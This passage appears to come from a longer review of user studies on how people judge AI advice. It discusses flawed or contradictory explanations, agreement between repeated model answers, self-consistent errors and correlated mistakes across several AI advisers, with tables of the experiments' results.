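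In a second experiment, by an overlapping team, the advice was always correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, asked 160 people, split evenly into four groups, to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. A language model, GPT-4o, supplied the advice and the explanations. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but described them in a way that fitted a different style. Participants could open a summary of each style to check.

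| | Correct with the AI's help | Correct afterwards, without help | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 46.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Advice and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 47.1% |

Because the advice was always right, accuracy with the AI's help shows how often people followed it. People who saw wrong explanations followed it 6.5 percentage points less often than those who saw right ones, a statistically significant difference. Some evidently noticed a conflict, or at least became less sure. But the group that saw wrong explanations still followed the advice 86% of the time, and their trust was almost as high as the other group's.

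Afterwards, Spitzer and colleagues asked everyone to describe the three styles. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6% on their descriptions, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the advice. This suggests that some of them believed and remembered the false reasons. The group that saw wrong explanations also did worse on new buildings than the group that saw correct explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

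### Errors in a chain of reasoning

A written argument can go wrong in more ways than a set of highlighted words. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared three kinds of error in the step-by-step reasoning that a model gives for its verdict. (Whether such reasoning is faithful is a separate question, which their experiment did not address.)

They took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, a short description and a label of acceptable or unacceptable. For every scenario they prepared one verdict that matched the label and one that did not. GPT-4V, a model that can read pictures as well as text, wrote reasoning for the verdicts, and an AI judge and two people checked that it was free of the errors under study. The researchers left some of these chains clean and altered the others in one of three ways:

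- In an omission, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- In a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning.
- In an invention, they added a believable detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

They also varied the tone at random. A hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", a confident one used phrases such as "without doubt", and a neutral one fell in between. Each of 800 online workers saw one item and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The workers then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

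The table's last column gives the share of people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and gave a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

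People noticed errors, and trust was lower where errors were easier to notice. However, 15.5% of people also reported an error in clean reasoning. Subtracting this false-alarm rate from the detection rates leaves about 54 percentage points for contradictions, 51 for invented details and 24 for omissions. These differences correspond to the factor *s* − *f* in the hopeful view's calculation. Other things being equal, an explanation whose flaws are omissions would therefore improve discrimination less than half as much as one whose flaws are contradictions.

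Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To find an omission, they have to work out what should have been there. They may also assume the writer left out a step because it was obvious. Sometimes they are right, so a missed omission is not always a failure of attention.

AI judges had the same difficulty. Six models caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Describing the possible kinds of error to an AI judge raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. People might also find more missing steps if they knew to look for them, but Park and colleagues did not test this. They found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning that the six models produced on their own.

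People who reported an error in altered reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for unaltered reasoning. Noticing an error may lower trust, but the researchers could not assign people to notice errors, so part of the difference may arise because people who already distrusted the system were more ready to report a mistake.

People reported fewer errors when the explanation had a confident tone. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Trust barely changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. The error-reporting rates seem to include cases with clean reasoning, since the average for altered reasoning alone was about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have led people to raise fewer false alarms as well as miss more real errors. Park and colleagues report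 that the effect was strongest for omissions, so at least part of it probably came from missed errors.

### How the verdict affects what people report

People often have their own view on a moral question before they read any reasoning. In this experiment, agreement with the verdict was closely correlated with trust in the system (0.82), and the results were very different depending on whether the verdict matched the label.

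| Reasoning | Reported an error, matching verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Trust, matching verdict | Trust, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The verdict affected trust more than any error did. People put more trust in a system that invented a detail but reached the expected verdict (3.02) than in one that reasoned without error to the opposite verdict (1.97).

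In Park and colleagues' study, people were about equally good at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning whether they agreed or disagreed with the verdict. Disagreeing mainly made them readier to say that there was an error. Park and colleagues conclude that people overlook flaws when they agree with the outcome, and people did report fewer errors of every kind in that case. But they also reported far fewer errors in clean reasoning. After subtracting those false alarms, the rates are 27 points for omissions, 51 for contradictions and 47 for invented details when people agreed with the verdict, and 21, 55 and 51 when they disagreed.

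This readiness may not be a bias, because someone who is sure that a conclusion is wrong has good reason to think the argument for it fails somewhere, even if she can't say where. The "clean" reasoning for an opposite verdict may also have contained a questionable moral assumption that the researchers' three categories did not cover. An expert could settle whether a step in mathematics was wrong, but the label here only records what the dataset's builders thought, so some participants will have rejected a matching verdict or accepted an opposite one.

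The wording of the task probably also raised detection rates. Before rating trust, every participant had to answer whether the reasoning contained an error, which could alert them to look for one. People who simply read an AI's answer would probably notice fewer errors. Reporting an error may also have made participants give a lower trust rating. Ordinary users seldom receive such a prompt, although Park and colleagues regard the question as a test of quick, ordinary scrutiny. Participants also did not have to act on the verdict, so the experiment measured attitudes rather than reliance.

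### Which kinds of quality reach users

Users notice an explanation's plausibility more reliably than its other qualities, since they can judge it just by reading. Plausibility can mislead them about good systems as well as bad ones. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) report an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

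People notice factual errors in an explanation when they can compare it with something in front of them. About two thirds of people reported an invented detail when they had the picture and were asked about errors. The birdwatchers reacted to three mismatched photographs but hardly to false descriptions. Most of the people who classified buildings followed the advice despite false reasons, even though they could have opened a summary of the styles. Making information available is evidently not enough if people have to look for it. Users may react differently to contradictions in ordinary language-model answers, because nobody asks them to search for errors there.

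Users mostly do not notice when an explanation is incomplete, even when asked to look for errors. None of these experiments shows that users notice when an explanation is unfaithful, except when it also looks wrong. A proper test would have to compare faithful and unfaithful explanations that users find equally plausible.

Most of these experiments also compared clearly right explanations with clearly wrong ones. A real explanation may be mostly accurate but have one weak step. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not established whether such differences of degree affect how well people understand an AI's decisions. If people miss 45% of deliberate contradictions when the verdict matches the label, they will probably miss a larger share of subtler faults.

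## Contradictions within an answer and differences between repeated answers

When researchers asked about errors, most people in the experiment on moral reasoning noticed the contradictions the researchers had deliberately added. Chatbot users may also notice, without being asked, that an answer contradicts itself or changes when they repeat the question. Noticing either takes no knowledge of the subject, so consistency looks like a promising way to judge advice that is otherwise hard to check. But it should change a person's trust only if right and wrong answers differ in how consistent they are.

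### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a user asks a model each question several times, and its first answer is right for 70% of the questions. The repeated answers agree in 90% of the cases where the first answer is right, and in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 100 questions, she can expect the following:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers agree | 63 | 9 | 72 |
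| Repeated answers disagree | 7 | 21 | 28 |

When the answers agree, the first one is right in 63 of 72 cases, or 87.5%. When they disagree, it is right in 7 of 28 cases, or 25%. The general rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is easiest to state in odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

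Before she repeats the question, the odds that the model is right are 7 to 3. Agreement between the answers is three times as common when the model is right as when it is wrong, so it raises the odds to 7 to 1. Disagreement is seven times as common when the model is wrong as when it is right, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 3.

The last fraction in the formula measures how diagnostic the cue is. If the answers agreed in 90% of cases whether the model was right or wrong, the fraction would be 1, and she should stay at 70% whether or not they agreed. If the model repeated its wrong answers more consistently than its right ones, agreement should make her trust it less.

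In the original example, a user who followed the model only when its answers agreed would follow 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. She would achieve this discrimination of 60 percentage points even if she knew nothing about the subject. The same calculation applies to contradictions within a single answer. But users seldom know how often a cue accompanies right and wrong answers, so they have to guess how informative it is.

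### Watching people use ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Each person answered a general factual question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. They then tried all three again using follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. They could send as many messages as they liked, but could not search the internet themselves.

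ChatGPT's first answer was right 34 times, and people's final answers matched it in 33 of these cases. It was wrong 13 times, and people's final answers matched it in 9 of these. Some of those who avoided its mistakes had noticed an inconsistency. ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each had hosted them twice. Another participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008, then to 2006. The participant noticed the change, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and got the right answer.

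After the follow-up prompts, people kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

Sources were more useful. Across both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of these cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

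### Explanations and sources in a controlled experiment

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes/no or either/or questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers wrote the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Theta's answer was right for half of the questions. Half of its answers included an explanation about a paragraph long, and half included links to three sources. Some answers had both and some had neither, so each person saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once. Participants never learned whether an answer was right.

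The table shows how often people's answers matched Theta's. Theta was right half the time, so anyone who always followed it would also have been right half the time.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
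| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions whose correct answers most people found implausible.

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as the persuasion view predicts. The increase was larger for right answers, but this may not mean that the explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, and people already followed so many of the wrong answers that there was less room for that number to rise.

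With sources alone, people followed right answers 6 percentage points more often and wrong answers 10 points less often, which is what a good explanation should achieve on the hopeful view. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed much of the drop in reliance on wrong answers. It also made people follow more of the right ones, so which display is better depends on the system's accuracy. If these rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, 74% of people's decisions would be correct with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

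Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and people who opened one still followed Theta's wrong answer in most cases.

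### Three explanations that contradicted themselves

When Kim and colleagues read through Theta's explanations, they found that 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves:

- One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- One stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.
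- One stated that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Without any explanation they followed about 73%, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. People also rated the contradictory explanations only slightly lower as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59 for consistent ones.

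The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions or assigned them at random, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others. People may have had better hunches about Brazil and echidnas than about the other topics. These contradictions also revealed the right answer. A reader who sees 64% for skin and 83% for lungs can answer the question from those two numbers without distrusting Theta in general.

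The experiment also could not show whether readers distrusted every answer that contradicted itself or could work out which of two conflicting statements was false. None of the 12 explanations of right answers contained a contradiction, so both kinds of reader would have got the same results on these questions. Telling them apart would require right answers with contradictory explanations too.

### Contradictions in right answers

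Some of the same researchers ran that experiment in August 2025 and reported it in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They gave 604 people the same kind of task with the same 12 questions. Theta was again right half the time, but this time half of its right answers and half of its wrong answers contradicted themselves. All the answers included explanations, and none included sources. In one right answer, Theta stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica's government had banned diving there completely, and then that licensed companies run diving tours.

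People followed 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the contradictory ones. Their own accuracy was 45.1% with consistent answers and 44.9% with contradictory ones. As in the loan experiment, these figures are enough to estimate how often people followed right and wrong advice.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent explanation | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
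| Contradictory explanation | 57% | 67% | −10 points |

A contradiction made people about 23 percentage points less likely to follow an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. People noticed the contradictions and acted on them, but could not tell which of the conflicting statements to believe. This casts doubt on the idea that people in the earlier experiment were telling right answers from wrong ones.

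It would be unfair to call the participants' wariness a mistake. Chen and colleagues had made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers, so a contradiction was no evidence that an answer was wrong. But the participants didn't know that and had no feedback from which to learn it. If contradictions accompany wrong answers more often in everyday use, the participants were right to be wary, and the experiment made a normally useful cue uninformative.

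It is less clear whether this normally works. Finding contradictions in 3 of 12 wrong explanations and none of 12 right ones is weak evidence, since chance could easily produce that difference. Kim and colleagues also obtained the wrong explanations by asking GPT-4o why a particular wrong answer was correct. A model that would otherwise have answered correctly may be especially likely to include facts that support the right answer. When a model makes an ordinary mistake and has no better answer to give, its explanation might be consistent.

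Suspicion can still be useful if it leads people to check. When answers were contradictory, people in the later experiment spent 77 seconds on each question instead of 57, and wrote a follow-up question 43% of the time instead of 22%. They got no replies and had no sources to open. The participant who asked about Tesla and Dropbox did get replies, and used them to resolve the conflict. In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, a contradiction makes checking more valuable because it lowers the person's belief that the AI is right.

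The experiment mainly tested whether short videos about language models affect how much people rely on the models' answers. Overall, reliance did not differ significantly between the videos. But people who watched a video presenting the models as machines followed 87% of consistent answers and only 57% of contradictory ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. This kind of message might therefore make people more alert to contradictions, though being more alert could not improve their judgment in this experiment.

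### Two or three answers to the same question

Language models produce text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most chatbots show only one answer, so users can't see whether repeated answers agree, which might help them judge whether the one shown is correct.

In a 2024 experiment, 252 participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers had edited the passages from answers by GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity.

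People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI lower than people who didn't. The two groups had similar average scores on the comprehension questions, but people who saw conflicting passages scored higher after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the share of passages that were right. This adjusted benefit appeared only among people who read two passages, not three. Several participants said the conflict had made them stop and read more carefully. Others who saw three passages took the majority answer.

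One of the three comprehension questions asked which country had the most laureates, and only the United Kingdom counted as correct. Someone who perfectly understood a passage that named Germany, and believed it, would get that question wrong. The improvement in comprehension is therefore partly an improvement in choosing the right answer.

The experiment also recorded whether people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was different. The table compares the combined results for people who saw one passage or several that agreed with the results for people who saw three passages, one of which disagreed with the other two.

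| | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The groups are small and everyone answered the same question, but the pattern resembles what Chen and colleagues later found. A single dissenting passage made people more reluctant to switch, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong.

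### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, compared three ways of showing people answers to one question. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and another ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about trust, mental effort and how human the system seemed.

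The display had no significant effect on any questionnaire. With so few participants, divided among four questions, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. The interviews are more informative because they show how differently people interpreted the same cue.

Some participants treated agreement between repeated answers as proof that the answer was correct. One who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the model must be drawing on a reliable source or database because it had given the same response ten times.

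People interpreted disagreement in different ways. One person who saw conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a person who asked who invented the light bulb thought the variety of facts showed that the model was knowledgeable, whether or not all of them were true. Another, who asked for advice on work-life balance, liked having more suggestions to choose from.

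These reactions are partly reasonable, because what a difference means depends on the question. Ten answers about Jupiter can all say that it is denser but give different reasons, and ten pieces of advice can differ and all be good. Differences are most informative when a question has only one right answer and the responses disagree about what it is.

The logic puzzle is an example of this. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, since Keira's brother must be younger than she is.

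Swoopes and colleagues wonder what would happen if a model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one. This happens in the ten answers to the puzzle that they print. Eight begin by stating that Keira has an elder brother, and only two begin by naming Clarissa instead. A reader who went with the majority would confidently choose Keira. But five of the eight go on to state that Keira's brother must be younger than her, which contradicts their opening sentence. A reader who noticed this and worked through the puzzle would find the right answer. The contradictions helped here because the puzzle contains everything needed to resolve them, unlike the questions about lungs and sunken cities.

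### Explanations that change as a system learns

Inconsistency over time doesn't always indicate unreliability. If a student gives a bad reason on Monday and a good one on Friday, the change should reassure her teacher.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) tested an early version of this idea with 17 undergraduates. The students watched a simulated system learn to classify black-and-white images, each three pixels by three. They knew the system had to learn that an image is positive if both of its top corners are white. In each of three sessions, the system made five predictions and received the correct label after each. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right.

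All three sessions used the same images and predictions, and only the explanations differed. The first session had none. In the second, the system highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to each prediction, and from the fourth round on these were the two top corners. In the third, the highlighting never settled on the corners. After each session, the students answered three questions.

| Answered yes | No explanations | Explanations became right | Explanations stayed wrong |
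|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

With 17 students, 12% is two people, so the percentages are rough. Every student also went through all three sessions, and being able to compare them may have widened the differences in the results. Still, the students trusted the system more when its explanations moved towards the right rule, even though this made the explanations less consistent from one round to the next.

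The students could do this only because they already knew the rule. Someone who didn't know it could have seen that the highlighting had stopped changing, but not whether it was in the right place. The students were also judging whether the system had learned, not whether to follow a particular prediction. The last row casts a little doubt on the view that suspicion leads to checking. When the explanations stayed wrong, fewer students wanted to test the system further, apparently because they had already made up their minds.

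### When a model is wrong every time

Repeating a question exposes mistakes that vary from answer to answer, but not those the model makes every time. Similarly, weighing yourself again on the same bathroom scale won't show that it always reads three kilos too heavy.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such mistakes are. For each science or trivia question, they recorded a model's most likely answer and then drew 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. They tested nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

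Larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that varied when the question was repeated, but they gave the same wrong answer each time about as often as smaller models did, or slightly more often. The models date from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for much more capable ones. If it does, agreement between repeated answers becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones as models improve.

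The earlier example shows why. The model gave 30 wrong answers in 100, of which 21 changed when the user asked again and 9 stayed the same. Suppose a better model gives only 7 wrong answers that change but still gives 9 that stay the same, and its right answers again stay the same 90% of the time.

| | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 70% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that nevertheless agree | 30% | 56% |
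| Right when the answers agree | 87.5% | 89% |
| Right when the answers disagree | 25% | 55% |

Agreement raised the chance of being right by 17.5 percentage points with the original model, but by only about five with the better model. Inconsistent answers from the better model are also no longer probably wrong, so a user who learned with the original model to reject every inconsistent answer would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

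The nine mistakes that persist across repeated answers are also the ones most likely to mislead people. Asking again doesn't reveal them, so a user like the one who wouldn't check Google would accept them all.

Automatic methods have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that scores how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 across four models at separating right answers from inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since the researchers selected self-consistent errors for having no variation. Some scores fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary, so the detector rates them as more likely to be wrong than the errors.

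If a model answers a question consistently, a user should therefore conclude that it would probably give the same answer again. She should trust that the answer is right only as far as the model's record on similar questions supports. Consistency is the weakest evidence of accuracy on subjects where the model may have learned a common misconception, and Tan and colleagues suggest such learning as one possible cause of these errors.

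One advantage of consistent mistakes is that people can learn to expect them, as with the blurred photographs of moles. Random mistakes follow no such pattern, but a user can often catch them by asking again. To discover a consistent mistake, the user needs evidence from outside the model, such as laboratory results.

Another model can sometimes provide such evidence, although agreement between separate advisers has its own problems. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This result covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that asking a different model is more likely to expose a self-consistent error than asking the same model again.

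## Agreement among AI advisers, data sources and the user's own expectations

A dermatologist who is unsure about a mole can ask a colleague. His agreement with her diagnosis gives her good reason to feel more confident if he examined the mole himself, but very little if he only read her notes. Users face the same problem when they consult several AI systems, or one system that draws on several kinds of data.

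### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is good evidence when advisers err independently, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose two advisers each answer 75% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56.25% of the questions and both are wrong on 6.25%. They therefore agree on 62.5%, and are right 90% of the time when they agree. If one adviser copies the other, they always agree, and the chance that they are right stays at 75%.

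Most real advisers fall somewhere in between. With *e* for each adviser's error rate and *r* for the correlation between their errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones),

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{(1-e)^2 + r\,e(1-e)}{1 - 2(1-r)\,e(1-e)}.$$

| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 86% |
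| 0.77 | 91% | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |

When two equally accurate advisers disagree on a yes/no question, each has a 50% chance of being right, no matter how correlated their errors are. A user who consults two similar systems should therefore learn little when they agree, but a good deal on the rare occasions when they disagree.

Language models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models' forecasts were probabilities, not yes/no answers, so the table only illustrates how much such a correlation might matter.

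In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but it was often outvoted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, so different brand names are weak evidence that models are independent.

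### A car's photographs and its specifications

A system that combines several kinds of data can show what it would conclude from each kind alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether this helps people judge the combined advice. Their 240 participants decided whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had determined the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice.

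The researchers queried GPT-5.1 three times about each car, always giving the asking price. One query added the photographs, another added the specifications (such as mileage and year), and the last added both. All participants saw the overall verdict from the last query. Half of them also saw the separate assessments from the other two queries, and half of each group saw written explanations.

Each person judged 16 cars. The two assessments agreed on eight and conflicted on the other eight. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right on six of the eight cars in each group. Agreement between the assessments therefore did not indicate whether the AI was right.

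Showing people the separate assessments raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes came entirely from cars on which the assessments agreed.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, assessments hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 points |
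| Agreement, assessments shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| Conflict, assessments hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 points |
| Conflict, assessments shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 points |

People took agreement as a reason to follow the AI but did not take conflict as a reason to doubt it, which is inconsistent. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 75% of the time and the assessments to agree on half the cars. If agreement raises her estimate to 85%, conflict has to lower it to 65%, because the two estimates must average to her original 75%.

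Visible conflict may have lowered reliance on the AI, but the extra assessments may have cancelled this effect by making the system look thorough, which can raise reliance for every car. Mishra and colleagues offer other explanations. The display didn't include an explanation of what a conflict meant for the AI's reliability. The photo-based assessment tended to favour "reasonable", so people may have discounted it when it disagreed. The researchers did not record whether people looked at the assessments at all.

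The explanations had a similar effect to the separate assessments. People who saw them followed 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't, and rejected 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%. Their decisions were about three percentage points more accurate, a significant gain on the planned one-sided test. The fall in rejecting wrong advice was small and could be due to chance. But the effect on following right advice did not differ significantly from the effect on following wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues reject the conclusion that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

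The explanations could hardly have helped people resolve a conflict, because each one supported only its own verdict and the researchers had told the model not to mention any conflict in the combined explanation. People who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. People would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

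The experiment was too small to detect modest improvements reliably. It had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3.70 points in accuracy between people who saw the assessments and people who didn't, and the observed difference was 2.2. For comparisons between two of the four groups, such as the effect of the assessments among people who also had explanations, the difference had to be 5.93 points to have the same chance of being detected. There were also only eight wrong verdicts each among the cars with agreement and the cars with conflict. The firmest result is that showing the assessments affected reliance differently under agreement and conflict. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

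People may treat agreement as proof because it is often good evidence in daily life, and counting how many sources agree is much easier than examining a car. They also seem to overlook whether the sources are independent. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Sami Yousif and colleagues in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count. In the car experiment, both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily have contained the same mistake about what such cars are worth.

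### Panels of AI advisers

Agreement was informative in experiments with panels of AI advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 online workers in Japan to make 50 predictions each, first alone and then with AI advice. Depending on the task, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. In the main experiment, 260 participants saw advice from one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases and gave a short explanation.

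Three advisers improved accuracy over one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not significantly in the reoffending task. Increasing the number to five did not improve it further.

The next table shows how often people switched to the single adviser's answer or the majority's when their first answer differed from the advice.

| | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
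|---|---|---|
| Income, one adviser | 59% | 51% |
| Income, three unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income, two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, one adviser | 36% | 27% |
| Reoffending, three unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, one adviser | 42% | 44% |
| Dating, three unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, two against one | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people much more likely to switch, whether the panel was right or wrong. When a panel was unanimous, they could barely tell whether its advice was correct. They still benefited from following unanimous panels, because those panels were right more often than divided ones. One participant explained that after repeatedly seeing views different from their own, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it."

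A single dissenter among five advisers made people switch to the majority's answer less often. In the reoffending task, people switched 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38% of the time when it split four to one. The rate fell from 65% to 42% in the dating task and from 88% to 74% in the income task, though the fall in the income task was not significant.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a dissenter eases the pressure to conform. This is a benefit only if it leads people to reject wrong advice, and there is little evidence that it does. In the reoffending task, when people initially disagreed with the majority, 67% of their final answers were correct with a unanimous panel but only 37% with one dissenter, mainly because they rejected more correct advice. People's answers still improved in all three tasks after they saw four-to-one advice, but they did not improve significantly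 after three-to-two advice, and several participants described divided panels as confusing.

In a follow-up, 88 people saw panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. These human features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

An experiment with chatbots suggests that people sometimes do think about whether advisers are independent. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed factual claims and policy questions with three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The researchers fixed in advance which agents would oppose the participant's opinion. On factual claims, people changed their minds fastest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two agreed with them.

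But some participants found the unanimous agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and held their own opinions more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that took their side as "yes-men" and gave the dissenter more credit. Because the agents' positions depended on the participant's opinion and not on the truth, the experiment measured persuasion and cannot show whether these suspicions improved judgment.

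### Second opinions

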